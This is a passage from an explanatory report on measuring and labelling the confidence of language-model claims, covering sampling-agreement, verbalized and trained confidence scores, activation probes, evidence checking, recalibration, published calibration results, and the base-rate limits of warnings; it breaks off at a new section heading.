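where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. For a long answer, a model first turns each claim into a question, such as "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" If eight of ten replies mean 1903 and two mean 1911, H is 0.50 (with natural logarithms). If all ten agree, it is 0. One weakness is that H describes the question and not the claim. It would be 0.50 whether the original answer said 1903 or 1911, whereas simple agreement would give the two dates very different scores.

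In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, methods that turn claims into questions did poorly. Their best AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for checking each claim directly against the new answers. A more elaborate method links claims and answers in a network and scores each claim by its position in the network. It beat the direct check by less than 0.01 at best.

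Agreement between repeated answers fails as a measure of confidence when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions, then drew three more answers to each. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, well below the 0.96 and 0.94 for the models' stated confidence. The test put agreement at a disadvantage, though, because three extra answers allow only four possible scores, and the software compared answers by their wording, so a correct answer phrased differently could count as disagreement.

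Generating repeated answers takes a lot of computation, but a provider can do it during training. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of several thousand questions, measured how well the answers agreed, and added a matching phrase such as "very likely" to each answer. They then trained the model on the results. On a scale where 0.5 means the phrases are unrelated to the model's agreement with itself and 1 means they match it perfectly, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training about two and a half on a single processor. Because the phrases reflect how consistently the model gives an answer, a model that repeats a misconception every time will be trained to label it as certain.

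### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalized confidence is the easiest score to get, because a user can just ask the model for it. Meyer and colleagues summarize the earlier research. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models can sometimes judge their own answers. One of their measures, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. In the same year, Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that for models tuned to follow instructions, asking directly could work better than using token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested more widely and found that models were systematically overconfident, that results depended heavily on how the question was asked, and that no single way of asking was best.

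The wording of the request still matters. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence in ways that should be equivalent, for instance by requesting the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from one. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 0.8 mark. If labels turned green at 0.8, up to one in eleven would change colour because of a change in a hidden instruction. (This rests on 99 questions, most of which the models answered correctly.)

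A model can state its confidence along with the answer, which takes a few extra tokens, or afterwards, which takes one more call. The stated confidence may be unrelated to whatever produced the answer, since a model can learn to write plausible numbers just as it learns to write plausible dates. Recent research therefore trains models to state confidence and corrects them against the facts.

### LoVeC

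*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of its answer. In one example, about the rare disease stiff person syndrome, the model gave 9 to a correct sentence about treatment, 4 to a false sentence naming a lack of dopamine as the cause, and 2 to a false sentence recommending antibiotics.

The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. A fact-checking model compares every sentence with evidence from the web and rates its truth from 0 to 10. The reward depends on how well the model's own score matches that rating. With both divided by ten, so that c is the score and f the truth rating, each sentence contributes

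1 + [ f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c) ] / R

where R is a constant that sets the scale. For a completely false sentence, f is 0 and the bracket reduces to log(1 − c). That is −0.11 for a score of 1, −0.69 for a score of 5 and −2.30 for a score of 9. A score of 10 would make it infinite, so the code limits the penalty.

The logarithm gives a model the highest average reward when its scores match how often it is right. Suppose that 70% of the sentences in which a model is equally confident are true. The average value of the bracket is then 0.7 log c + 0.3 log(1 − c), which is highest at c = 0.7. If the penalty were the distance between score and truth, it would average 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, or 0.7 − 0.4c, and the model would do best by claiming full confidence in all of these sentences. In the researchers' comparison, the logarithmic reward gave an ECE of 0.025, the squared-distance reward 0.087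 and the distance reward 0.108. The squared-distance reward also favours honest scores in theory, but it penalises confident errors less than the logarithmic one does, which may explain its higher ECE.

The training has two versions. In the GRPO version (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question, and a frozen copy of the same model rates them using the evidence. In the DPO version (direct preference optimization), the model learns from pairs of identical texts, one with scores that match the ratings of the fact-checker, GPT-4o, and one with random scores. On 312 sentences, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating, nearly as well as two human annotators agreed with each other (0.91).

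Zhang and colleagues compared LoVeC with LUQ, a leading method based on repeated answers, on three sets of questions. WildHallu covers things that people had asked chatbots about, Bios covers people, and PopQA covers a mixture including cities, films and companies. Training used only WildHallu questions, separate from those in the test. These are the results for the DPO version on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024:

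| Questions | ECE, LUQ | ECE, LoVeC | Brier score, LUQ | Brier score, LoVeC | Correlation with truth, LUQ | Correlation with truth, LoVeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | 0.215 | 0.054 | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Bios | 0.295 | 0.061 | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| PopQA | 0.232 | 0.040 | 0.167 | 0.103 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The correlation is a rank correlation, so it reflects only the order of the scores. LoVeC is much better calibrated than LUQ, but it orders sentences only slightly better or about as well. The researchers don't appear to have recalibrated LUQ's scores, which might have closed much of the calibration gap. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the correlation by about five points, so repeated answers still add information that the trained scores lack.

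LoVeC's other advantage is speed. It processed 792 test questions about 20 times faster than LUQ on the same hardware, and Zhang and colleagues say it is 10 to 20 times faster than sampling methods in general. LUQ is slower because it has to write many answers and compare them, whereas LoVeC adds a few tokens to each sentence of one answer.

The model still gives high scores to some false sentences. In an answer about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony, it gave 8 to a false sentence saying that the decision assigned the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of court-appointed advisers. Three sentences later, it gave 10 to the correct statement that the trial judge is the gatekeeper. Like whole-answer scores, these scores are also ambiguous, because the fact-checker gives partly correct sentences a middling rating.

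### CURE

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes CURE, which scores individual claims. The model first reasons about the question, noting what it recalls and where it is unsure. It then lists its claims with a confidence for each, for example 0.3 for a date of birth it couldn't confirm. Finally, it writes the answer from this list and prints the confidence beside each claim. Because the model lists the claims before writing the answer, no extractor has to recover them from the text, although the model could still alter a claim as it writes.

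The training has three stages. In the first, the model learns the format and is rewarded for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning. In the second, software checks the claims against search results, and another model corrects any confidence score that doesn't fit the result. In the third, the model being trained learns to prefer the corrected version over its own. Both versions contain the same claims, so the model learns only to adjust its confidence.

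The last stage trains for accuracy. A true claim adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This stage leaves out the tokens that express confidence, because training for accuracy and calibration together had pushed about 95% of the model's confidence scores above 0.9. As the share of true claims grew, high confidence usually earned a higher reward.

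The share of correct claims from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed factual answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. On FactBench, which is based on questions from real users, the share was 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that trained only for accuracy. The model still included roughly as many of the relevant facts as before.

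The confidence scores improved less. Compared with scores from the original model's token probabilities, CURE's scores raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67 on FactBench and from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact. On biographies the original scores were better, with AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.68 and ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189. Even at an AUROC of 0.67, a false claim gets a higher score than a true one about a third of the time. So CURE is stronger evidence for attention to uncertainty as a way to make answers more accurate than as a way to produce good labels. Both CURE and LoVeC have been tried only on small models, and a large provider would have far more data and computing power for the same kind of training.

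### Reading the model's internal activations

Between reading a token and predicting the next one, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to find signs of error in them. In its simplest form it calculates, for each token,

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations from one layer of the model, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here p is the probability that the token belongs to a false statement, so a confidence score would be 1 − p.

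Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect made-up names, dates, citations and similar details. For training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each such detail in thousands of long answers as supported or not. On answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Preparing the training data was expensive, but running the probe takes very little computation because the activations already exist, so a provider could mark a doubtful date as soon as it appears.

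These probes are designed to detect false details rather than false claims. In "Marie Curie was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne", every name is real, and an error would be in the word "first". The probes sometimes detected such broader errors too, though the researchers hadn't designed them to. A probe can also learn the mistakes in its training labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of a sample of 50.

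Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, but an outsider can give the finished text to a different, open model and read that model's activations instead. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried this with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, to find the exact token where a false passage begins. An outside model could find these tokens as well as the model that wrote the text, or better, even when the outside model was smaller. The task is hard for both. In the most precise result for a model reading its own activations, about half of the alarms were right, and they covered less than a quarter of the false passages.

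### Checking against evidence

The methods that researchers use to measure factual accuracy, such as SAFE and FActScore, can also produce labels. Software searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model judges whether the results support it, contradict it or are inconclusive. To get a probability as well as a verdict, a provider could have the model output one, or use how often each kind of verdict has been right in the past. If 95% of claims with the verdict "supported" turned out to be true, all such claims could get 0.95, but this second method would produce only as many different labels as there are kinds of verdict.

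Evidence can expose a misconception that a model repeats every time with full confidence. Having a second model cross-examine the first is an attempt to do the same with fewer resources. On the misconception questions where Abbasli and colleagues' own method had failed, cross-examination cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.412 to 0.112. But the AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance, so the scores would still have misled readers about which claims to doubt.

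Checking claims by web search also produces errors. Obeso and colleagues tested their checker by planting 904 errors in passages adapted from Wikipedia. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details. At that rate, an answer with 25 correct details would have about four wrongly flagged. Newer models should do better, but no checker can use a web search to confirm information that isn't online, and web pages repeat misconceptions. Searching is also the slowest method, since one sentence can contain many claims and each may need several searches and model calls.

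### Recalibrating the scores

Raw scores from any of these methods can be systematically too high or too low. The two usual corrections, fitted to claims of known truth, first convert a score p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then convert the result back with the function σ:

Temperature scaling: p′ = σ( log-odds(p) / T )

Platt scaling: p′ = σ( a × log-odds(p) + b )

Temperature scaling fits one number, T. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.60 becomes 0.55, which would suit an overconfident model. A score of 0.5 is always left unchanged. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down. In the example of ten invented claims, a system gave every true claim 0.6 and every false one 0.5. These scores were poorly calibrated but perfectly ordered, so Platt scaling with a = 20 and b = −4 makes them excellent, giving the true claims 0.98 and the false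 ones 0.02.

Neither formula can fix a poor ranking of claims. Both are increasing functions (Platt scaling as long as a is positive), so the claims stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change.

The correction is also not guaranteed to help. In Abbasli and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.241 to 0.057 for Mistral 7B on the misconception questions, but Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.232 for GPT-4o on trivia.

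Another approach sorts scores into bins and replaces each with the share of claims in its bin that were true. Amit and colleagues found that this gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared but made ranking worse, since every claim in a bin ends up with the same score. Separate corrections for different subjects can change the order as well, and sometimes for the better. If a model is overconfident about drug doses but not about geography, lowering only its medical scores would move doubtful doses below sound statements about rivers. (Conformal filtering also relies on claims with known answers, but uses them to decide which claims to remove.)

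### Delay and cost for a long answer

The figures are for a biography with 25 claims in five sentences, roughly the proportions in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. Those for agreement and for turning claims into questions follow from their formulas, with ten repeated answers for agreement and five replies to each question for the question method. The figures for evidence assume only one search and one verdict per claim.

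| Method | Extra model calls | Comparisons or searches | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1, to extract claims | none | token probabilities |
| Agreement, each claim against whole answers | 11 | 250 comparisons | ability to repeat the question |
| Agreement, claims turned into questions | 176 | 125 comparisons | ability to ask questions |
| Confidence stated with the answer | none | none | the model's text |
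| LoVeC | none | none | the model itself, for training |
| Probe | none | none | internal activations |
| Evidence | at least 26 | at least 25 searches | the answer's text |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to the computation required. Most of the 176 calls produce a single question or a short reply, whereas each of the ten repeated answers is as long as the original. Measuring agreement therefore requires generating about eleven times as much text as writing the answer once. Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five repeated answers, and stopping there would reduce the multiple to about six.

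How long readers wait for the labels depends on which steps can run at the same time. A provider can generate all the repeated answers at once, so the added wait might be only about the time it takes to generate one more answer and make the comparisons. Searches can also run in parallel. With either method, the text would appear before the labels, and some readers will have moved on by the time the labels arrive. LoVeC and probes can supply scores while the answer is still appearing. CURE needs no repeated answers, but it delays the answer itself because the model must first write out its reasoning and a list of claims.

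A large provider could therefore afford to use token probabilities, probes or trained verbal scores on every answer. To save money, it could reserve repeated answers and searches for claims that score low on the cheaper method, or for subjects such as medicine. However, a false claim to which the model assigns high confidence would score high, so outside those subjects the provider would not check it by search.

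An outsider, such as a researcher or a regulator's contractor, can ask a model for its confidence, repeat questions or check claims against evidence without the provider's help. Repeating questions gives comparable results only if the model version and settings stay the same, and the service through which Meyer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 didn't let them set the degree of randomness. An outsider can't compute scores from token probabilities or a probe unless the provider gives access to its system, but can still audit the labels based on those scores.

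## How closely confidence scores match the facts

AI companies publish very little about the calibration of their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gives results on dozens of tests, but none includes a calibration result, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did. The measurements therefore come mostly from outside researchers, and most cover answers to single questions. There is much less evidence on the separate claims within a longer answer.

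### Fifteen models on 200 questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions fell into four equal groups: picturing how objects move, exact arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers kept the questions private so that no model could have learned the answers. They asked the models for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant guessing among the four options.

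Someone who guesses every time and correctly reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Guessing is an odd baseline, though, because a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer scores 0.21, worse than the guesser, although it answers far more questions correctly. A fairer baseline is a(1 − a), the score each model would have had if it had reported its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer. The last column shows this baseline for eight of the models.

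| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one figure for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
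| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6's confidence scores cut its squared error by more than 40% compared with giving every answer the same score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores did no better than a single score would have, and Flash-Lite's did worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's scores were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105 and the lowest expected calibration error of all, 0.053.

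On questions whose answers nobody could know, the better models mostly gave 25% confidence, which was slightly too low because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. This result is encouraging, but the prompt had told the models when to use 25%. The questions were also all in English and multiple choice, whereas a model writing about Marie Curie has to supply dates without four options to choose from.

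### Hard questions and overconfidence

Like people, models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 after registering their analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school entrance exam, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on science trivia.

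A likely reason is that a model's confidence only loosely tracks how hard the questions are. If a harder set of questions lowers accuracy by 30 points but confidence by only 15, a previously calibrated model becomes 15 points overconfident.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers had models guess the age at death of someone who had already reached a given age. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these probabilities with official US life tables. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated than those that don't, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

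More recent models can still be badly overconfident. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a "data room", a folder of invented finance and insurance documents, with 41 questions that mostly required combining facts from several of them. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. These are the results for answers with a confidence of 90 or more:

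| Model | Documents | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | whole folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | whole folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Fable 5 was close to calibrated in this range, and it gave lower scores to more of its answers. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol scored all its answers at 90 or above. Recalibration could bring that 98% down to about 82%, but every answer would still get nearly the same label.

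The gap of about 16 points is probably overstated, because the grading software required particular wording and marked some correct answers wrong for using another date format or company name. Accepting these variants changed 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of the total for all six models. Sánchez also found that 72% of the six models' wrong answers from the whole folder had a confidence of 80 or more. A fuller but provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%.

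The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the hardest task. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%. Part of the gap comes from the design, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to select ones whose estimates are too high. The estimates were also forecasts of the model's own success, which may behave differently from confidence in a fact. The model still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71), so a mathematician could reasonably have used the estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

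### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Within the main product lines, newer models' confidence scores usually match the facts better than older models' do. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the Brier score (lower is better) of Anthropic's Opus models fell from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and 0.103 (4.6), and that of its Sonnet models fell from 0.251 to 0.183 and 0.145. The score of Google's Pro models fell from 0.213 to 0.103. However, the worst model in the study, the small and cheap Flash-Lite, was also one of Google's newest.

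A test on images supports the same conclusion. For *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 198 portraits to 14 models in June 2026 and to five new releases about four weeks later, asking whether each was a photograph or AI-generated. Most of the June models were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. Confidence was within six points of accuracy for all five July models, and within 0.1 for GPT-5.6-sol. The best Brier score improved from 0.098 to 0.070. The June group included some older and cheaper models, so this is not a clean comparison of generations. Even the July models were at most 12 points more confident when right than when wrong, so a reader would have had trouble spotting errors from the scores.

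GPT-5.6-sol was almost exactly calibrated on portraits but about 16 points overconfident in the data room. Even if bad grading explains part of the difference, a provider can't assume that a model calibrated on one task is calibrated on others.

Newer models also respond better to instructions about confidence. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, which is close to what a provider's software would do when checking claims against evidence. When Hsiao warned the models that they had been overconfident before and asked them to argue both sides, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. The newer group of models lost little accuracy with these added instructions, while the older group lost a significant amount.

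A brief search found no calibration study of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The nearest substitute is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does neither when a model declines to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 but has the highest accuracy, at 68%. In an earlier Artificial Analysis table, the highest accuracy was GPT-5.5's 57%.

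If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions and declined about 10%. So of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds and declined the rest. The test doesn't show how confident it was in those wrong answers. Anthropic has reported a related problem in another recent model, Claude Opus 5, which confidently stated an answer it was unsure of in a "surprising number of cases".

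### Claims inside longer answers

In the most recent claim-level test, which was small, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence score for every claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with the people's Wikipedia articles, without seeing the scores. It found that the articles supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.88.

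This is a good result, but each of the five false claims accounts for a fifth of that AUROC, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90. The task was probably also easier than normal writing, because DeepSeek could choose the five facts it knew best. The result also depended on careful checking by the researchers, who found that Sonnet 5 was wrong about 15 of the 20 claims it had first marked as contradicted. Without that correction, DeepSeek would have appeared to make four times as many errors, most of them confident.

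The August 2026 study by Abbasli and colleagues covers more models, all of them from 2025 or earlier. These are the ECE figures for its claim-level method:

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.200 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.123 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.126 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.087 | 0.066 |

GPT-4o's two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the researchers chose the best mixture of signals for each model and set of questions. For GPT-4o, the trivia figure uses agreement between repeated answers, and the misconceptions figure uses stated confidence. The 0.006 is also less impressive than it looks, because AUROC on the same claims was only 0.62.

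The researchers attribute the 0.412 to misconceptions that GPT-4o stated with confidence, but another of their results doesn't fit that explanation. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, they report an area under the risk–coverage curve of 0.002. This area is the average error rate among the claims a user accepts, starting with the most confident and gradually adding the rest. Since ranking the claims by confidence did no better than chance, a figure that low implies that well under 1% of them counted as false. In that case, the 0.412 would reflect too little confidence instead of too much. The study is therefore good evidence that calibration on trivia doesn't carry over to other questions, but weak evidence of overconfidence in misconceptions. The case for such overconfidence has to rest on how false premises work and on other experiments.

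### Why false premises defeat stated confidence

Suppose a user asks, "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature?" She never did. A model that accepts the premise will look for the most plausible year, perhaps 1911, and may report how sure it is of the year. But the claim "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1911" is true only if both the premise and the year are right:

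P(claim) = P(premise) × P(year, given the premise)

If the model reports only the second factor, it may give 0.9 where the correct score is practically zero.

When a question rests on a false premise, asking it repeatedly doesn't expose the error, because every answer starts from that premise. Correcting the confidence scores using ordinary trivia questions doesn't help either, because the correction doesn't distinguish sound questions from unsound ones. Exposing the error takes outside evidence, such as a list of literature laureates.

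*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that part of the problem is unavoidable. Take the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should state the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. Suppose the model must respond correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in each case. If its output depends only on the question, it behaves the same way in both cases, so its probabilities of answering and declining must add up to at least 2(1 − ε). For any ε below 0.5, that sum is more than 1, which is impossible.

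The proof is sound, but it is a limited argument against labels. A real model has learned from text about the world, so it has information about which case it is in when the person or study is well known. The proof also doesn't account for a label's ability to express doubt. If half of such obscure studies exist, and the model correctly reports the conclusions of those that do, a 50% label is calibrated even though the model can't tell which ones are real.

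Mason and Anand's experiment is more worrying. They asked four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, about real facts and plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name or a conference talk that never happened. The models reported their highest confidence on the inventions. AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so a reader who trusted the higher-scored answers would have done worse than one who ignored the scores. An uncertainty measure based on the models' token probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.76, but it also failed on citations because it showed less uncertainty about the words in invented references than in real ones.

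This conflicts with the high AUROCs that Meyer and colleagues found for the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested more capable models, but they also used ordinary trivia questions with no traps. Nobody appears to have tested a frontier model on Mason and Anand's questions, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the models. Results on the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench suggest that frontier models can recognize at least some questions they can't answer. But a question about an invented syndrome looks like a normal medical question, so it is harder to recognize as unanswerable than one about the colour of a kiosk the model never observed.

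Frontier models' stated confidence is probably informative on ordinary questions and less reliable, by an unknown amount, on questions about invented subjects. A provider can't fix this by reversing the scores, because that would make the ranking wrong for questions about real subjects.

### Errors that a good average hides

Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, and a collection can be calibrated as a whole while its parts are not. Suppose a provider labels 1,000 claims 90%:

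| Topic | Claims | Label | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 900 | 90% | 837 | 93% |
| Drug doses | 100 | 90% | 63 | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero overall, but more than a third of the claims given to someone who asks only about drug doses will be false.

The figures are invented, but the pattern also appears in real tests. In tests by Michael and colleagues, the same models were too confident about logic problems and not confident enough about science. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 recognized every AI-generated portrait but also called 23% of the real photographs AI-generated. Its average confidence was about 83%, a little below its overall accuracy of 89%. If it was about equally confident on both kinds of image, it was 17 points underconfident on the AI-generated portraits and six points overconfident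 on the photographs.

There is less evidence on whether calibration varies between languages, dates and groups of users, but there are good reasons to expect that it does. Michael and colleagues used only English questions, as did ConfidenceBench. Models are trained on much less text in some languages, and their confidence in those languages may not fall as far as their accuracy does. Facts change after training ends, so a claim about who holds an office can become false while its score stays at 97%. Patients put false premises into their questions more often than pharmacists do, for example by repeating a rumour about a drug, so the same labels could be reliable for pharmacists but not for patients.

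A provider can narrow these gaps by correcting scores separately for each subject and language, but it will never have enough checked claims to do this for every combination. A system may be calibrated for medical questions overall and for Portuguese questions overall, but not for medical questions in Portuguese.

### What happens when the model changes

A correction fitted to one model's raw confidence scores may be wrong after the model is updated. Suppose that 75% of the claims an assistant scored 0.9 were true, so the provider prints 75% beside them. If 92% of the claims scored 0.9 are true after an update, the software still prints 75%, and readers spend time checking claims that are nearly always right. Labels that are too high are more dangerous. If the new model gives 0.97 to the same doubtful claims that used to get 0.9, their labels go up although the claims are no more reliable.

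Training can change a model's confidence a lot while changing its knowledge little. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Accuracy on a set of exam questions rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 0.13 when calculated from the probabilities of the answer options. Putting the questions in chat format added nearly 0.03 more. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user, so changing how the software presents a claim for scoring could change its label.

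An update can also change which claims the assistant makes. Anthropic reports that, when answering from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Labels fitted to Mythos 5 would not have been tested on these additional answers, which are probably less certain.

Even a single model's calibration can vary with its settings. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 when set to reason briefly and 0.117 at its standard setting. A provider that shortened the reasoning at busy times would change the calibration of its labels without releasing a new model. Major releases can also be only weeks apart, so a calibration test could be out of date by the time anyone publishes it.

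### Two false claims in forty

Even a fairly good warning will mostly mark true claims if errors are rare. In a long answer with 40 claims, two of them false, a warning that marks 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones would mark an average of 1.4 false claims and 3.8 true ones. These rates are realistic, since they give a two-level label an AUROC of 0.80, equal to the best that Bouchard and colleagues found for claims.

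On average, the warning marks 1.4 of the two false claims and 3.8 of the 38 true ones, about five in all. Only 27% of the marked claims are false (1.4 out of 5.2). Of the 34.8 unmarked claims, 0.6 are false, so 98.3% are true, compared with 95% of the original 40. A reader who checks the five marked claims and corrects any errors cuts the expected number of false claims from 2 to 0.6. But if the warning marks each false claim independently, it has only a 49% chance of marking both.

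The result changes as models become more accurate, even if the warning works exactly as well as before:

| Claims that are true | False claims in 40 | Claims marked | Marked claims that are false | Unmarked claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 8.8 | 64% | 92.3% |
| 90% | 4 | 6.4 | 44% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 2 | 5.2 | 27% | 98.3% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 4.2 | 7% | 99.7% |

As models become more accurate, their warnings must also improve for each mark to stay as informative. At 95% accuracy, there are about three false alarms for every error caught, so about 27% of marked claims are false. At 99%, there are 14 false alarms per error caught, and the reader still sees about four marks per answer. Keeping the share of marked claims that are false at 27% would require cutting false alarms from 10% of true claims to about 2%.

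A percentage works better here than a warning sign. In the 95% case, a calibrated label on the marked claims would be 73%, since most of them are true. In the 99% case it would be 93%, and the reader could decide whether a 7% risk of error was worth a search. But when nearly all claims are true, useful labels have to be precise enough to distinguish 93% from 99.7%, a difference much smaller than most calibration errors that researchers have measured on current models.

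The table also assumes that the warning will still catch 70% of errors, which may be optimistic. As models improve, their low-confidence errors may disappear first, and confidence scores catch those most easily. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be misconceptions and false premises, which models state with confidence.

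## How readers understand confidence labels

Readers often misunderstand what a calibrated label of 85% means, and those who understand it may still not change their opinion of the answer much. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one label for a whole answer, so it only partly applies to labels on individual claims.

### What people think "85% confident" means

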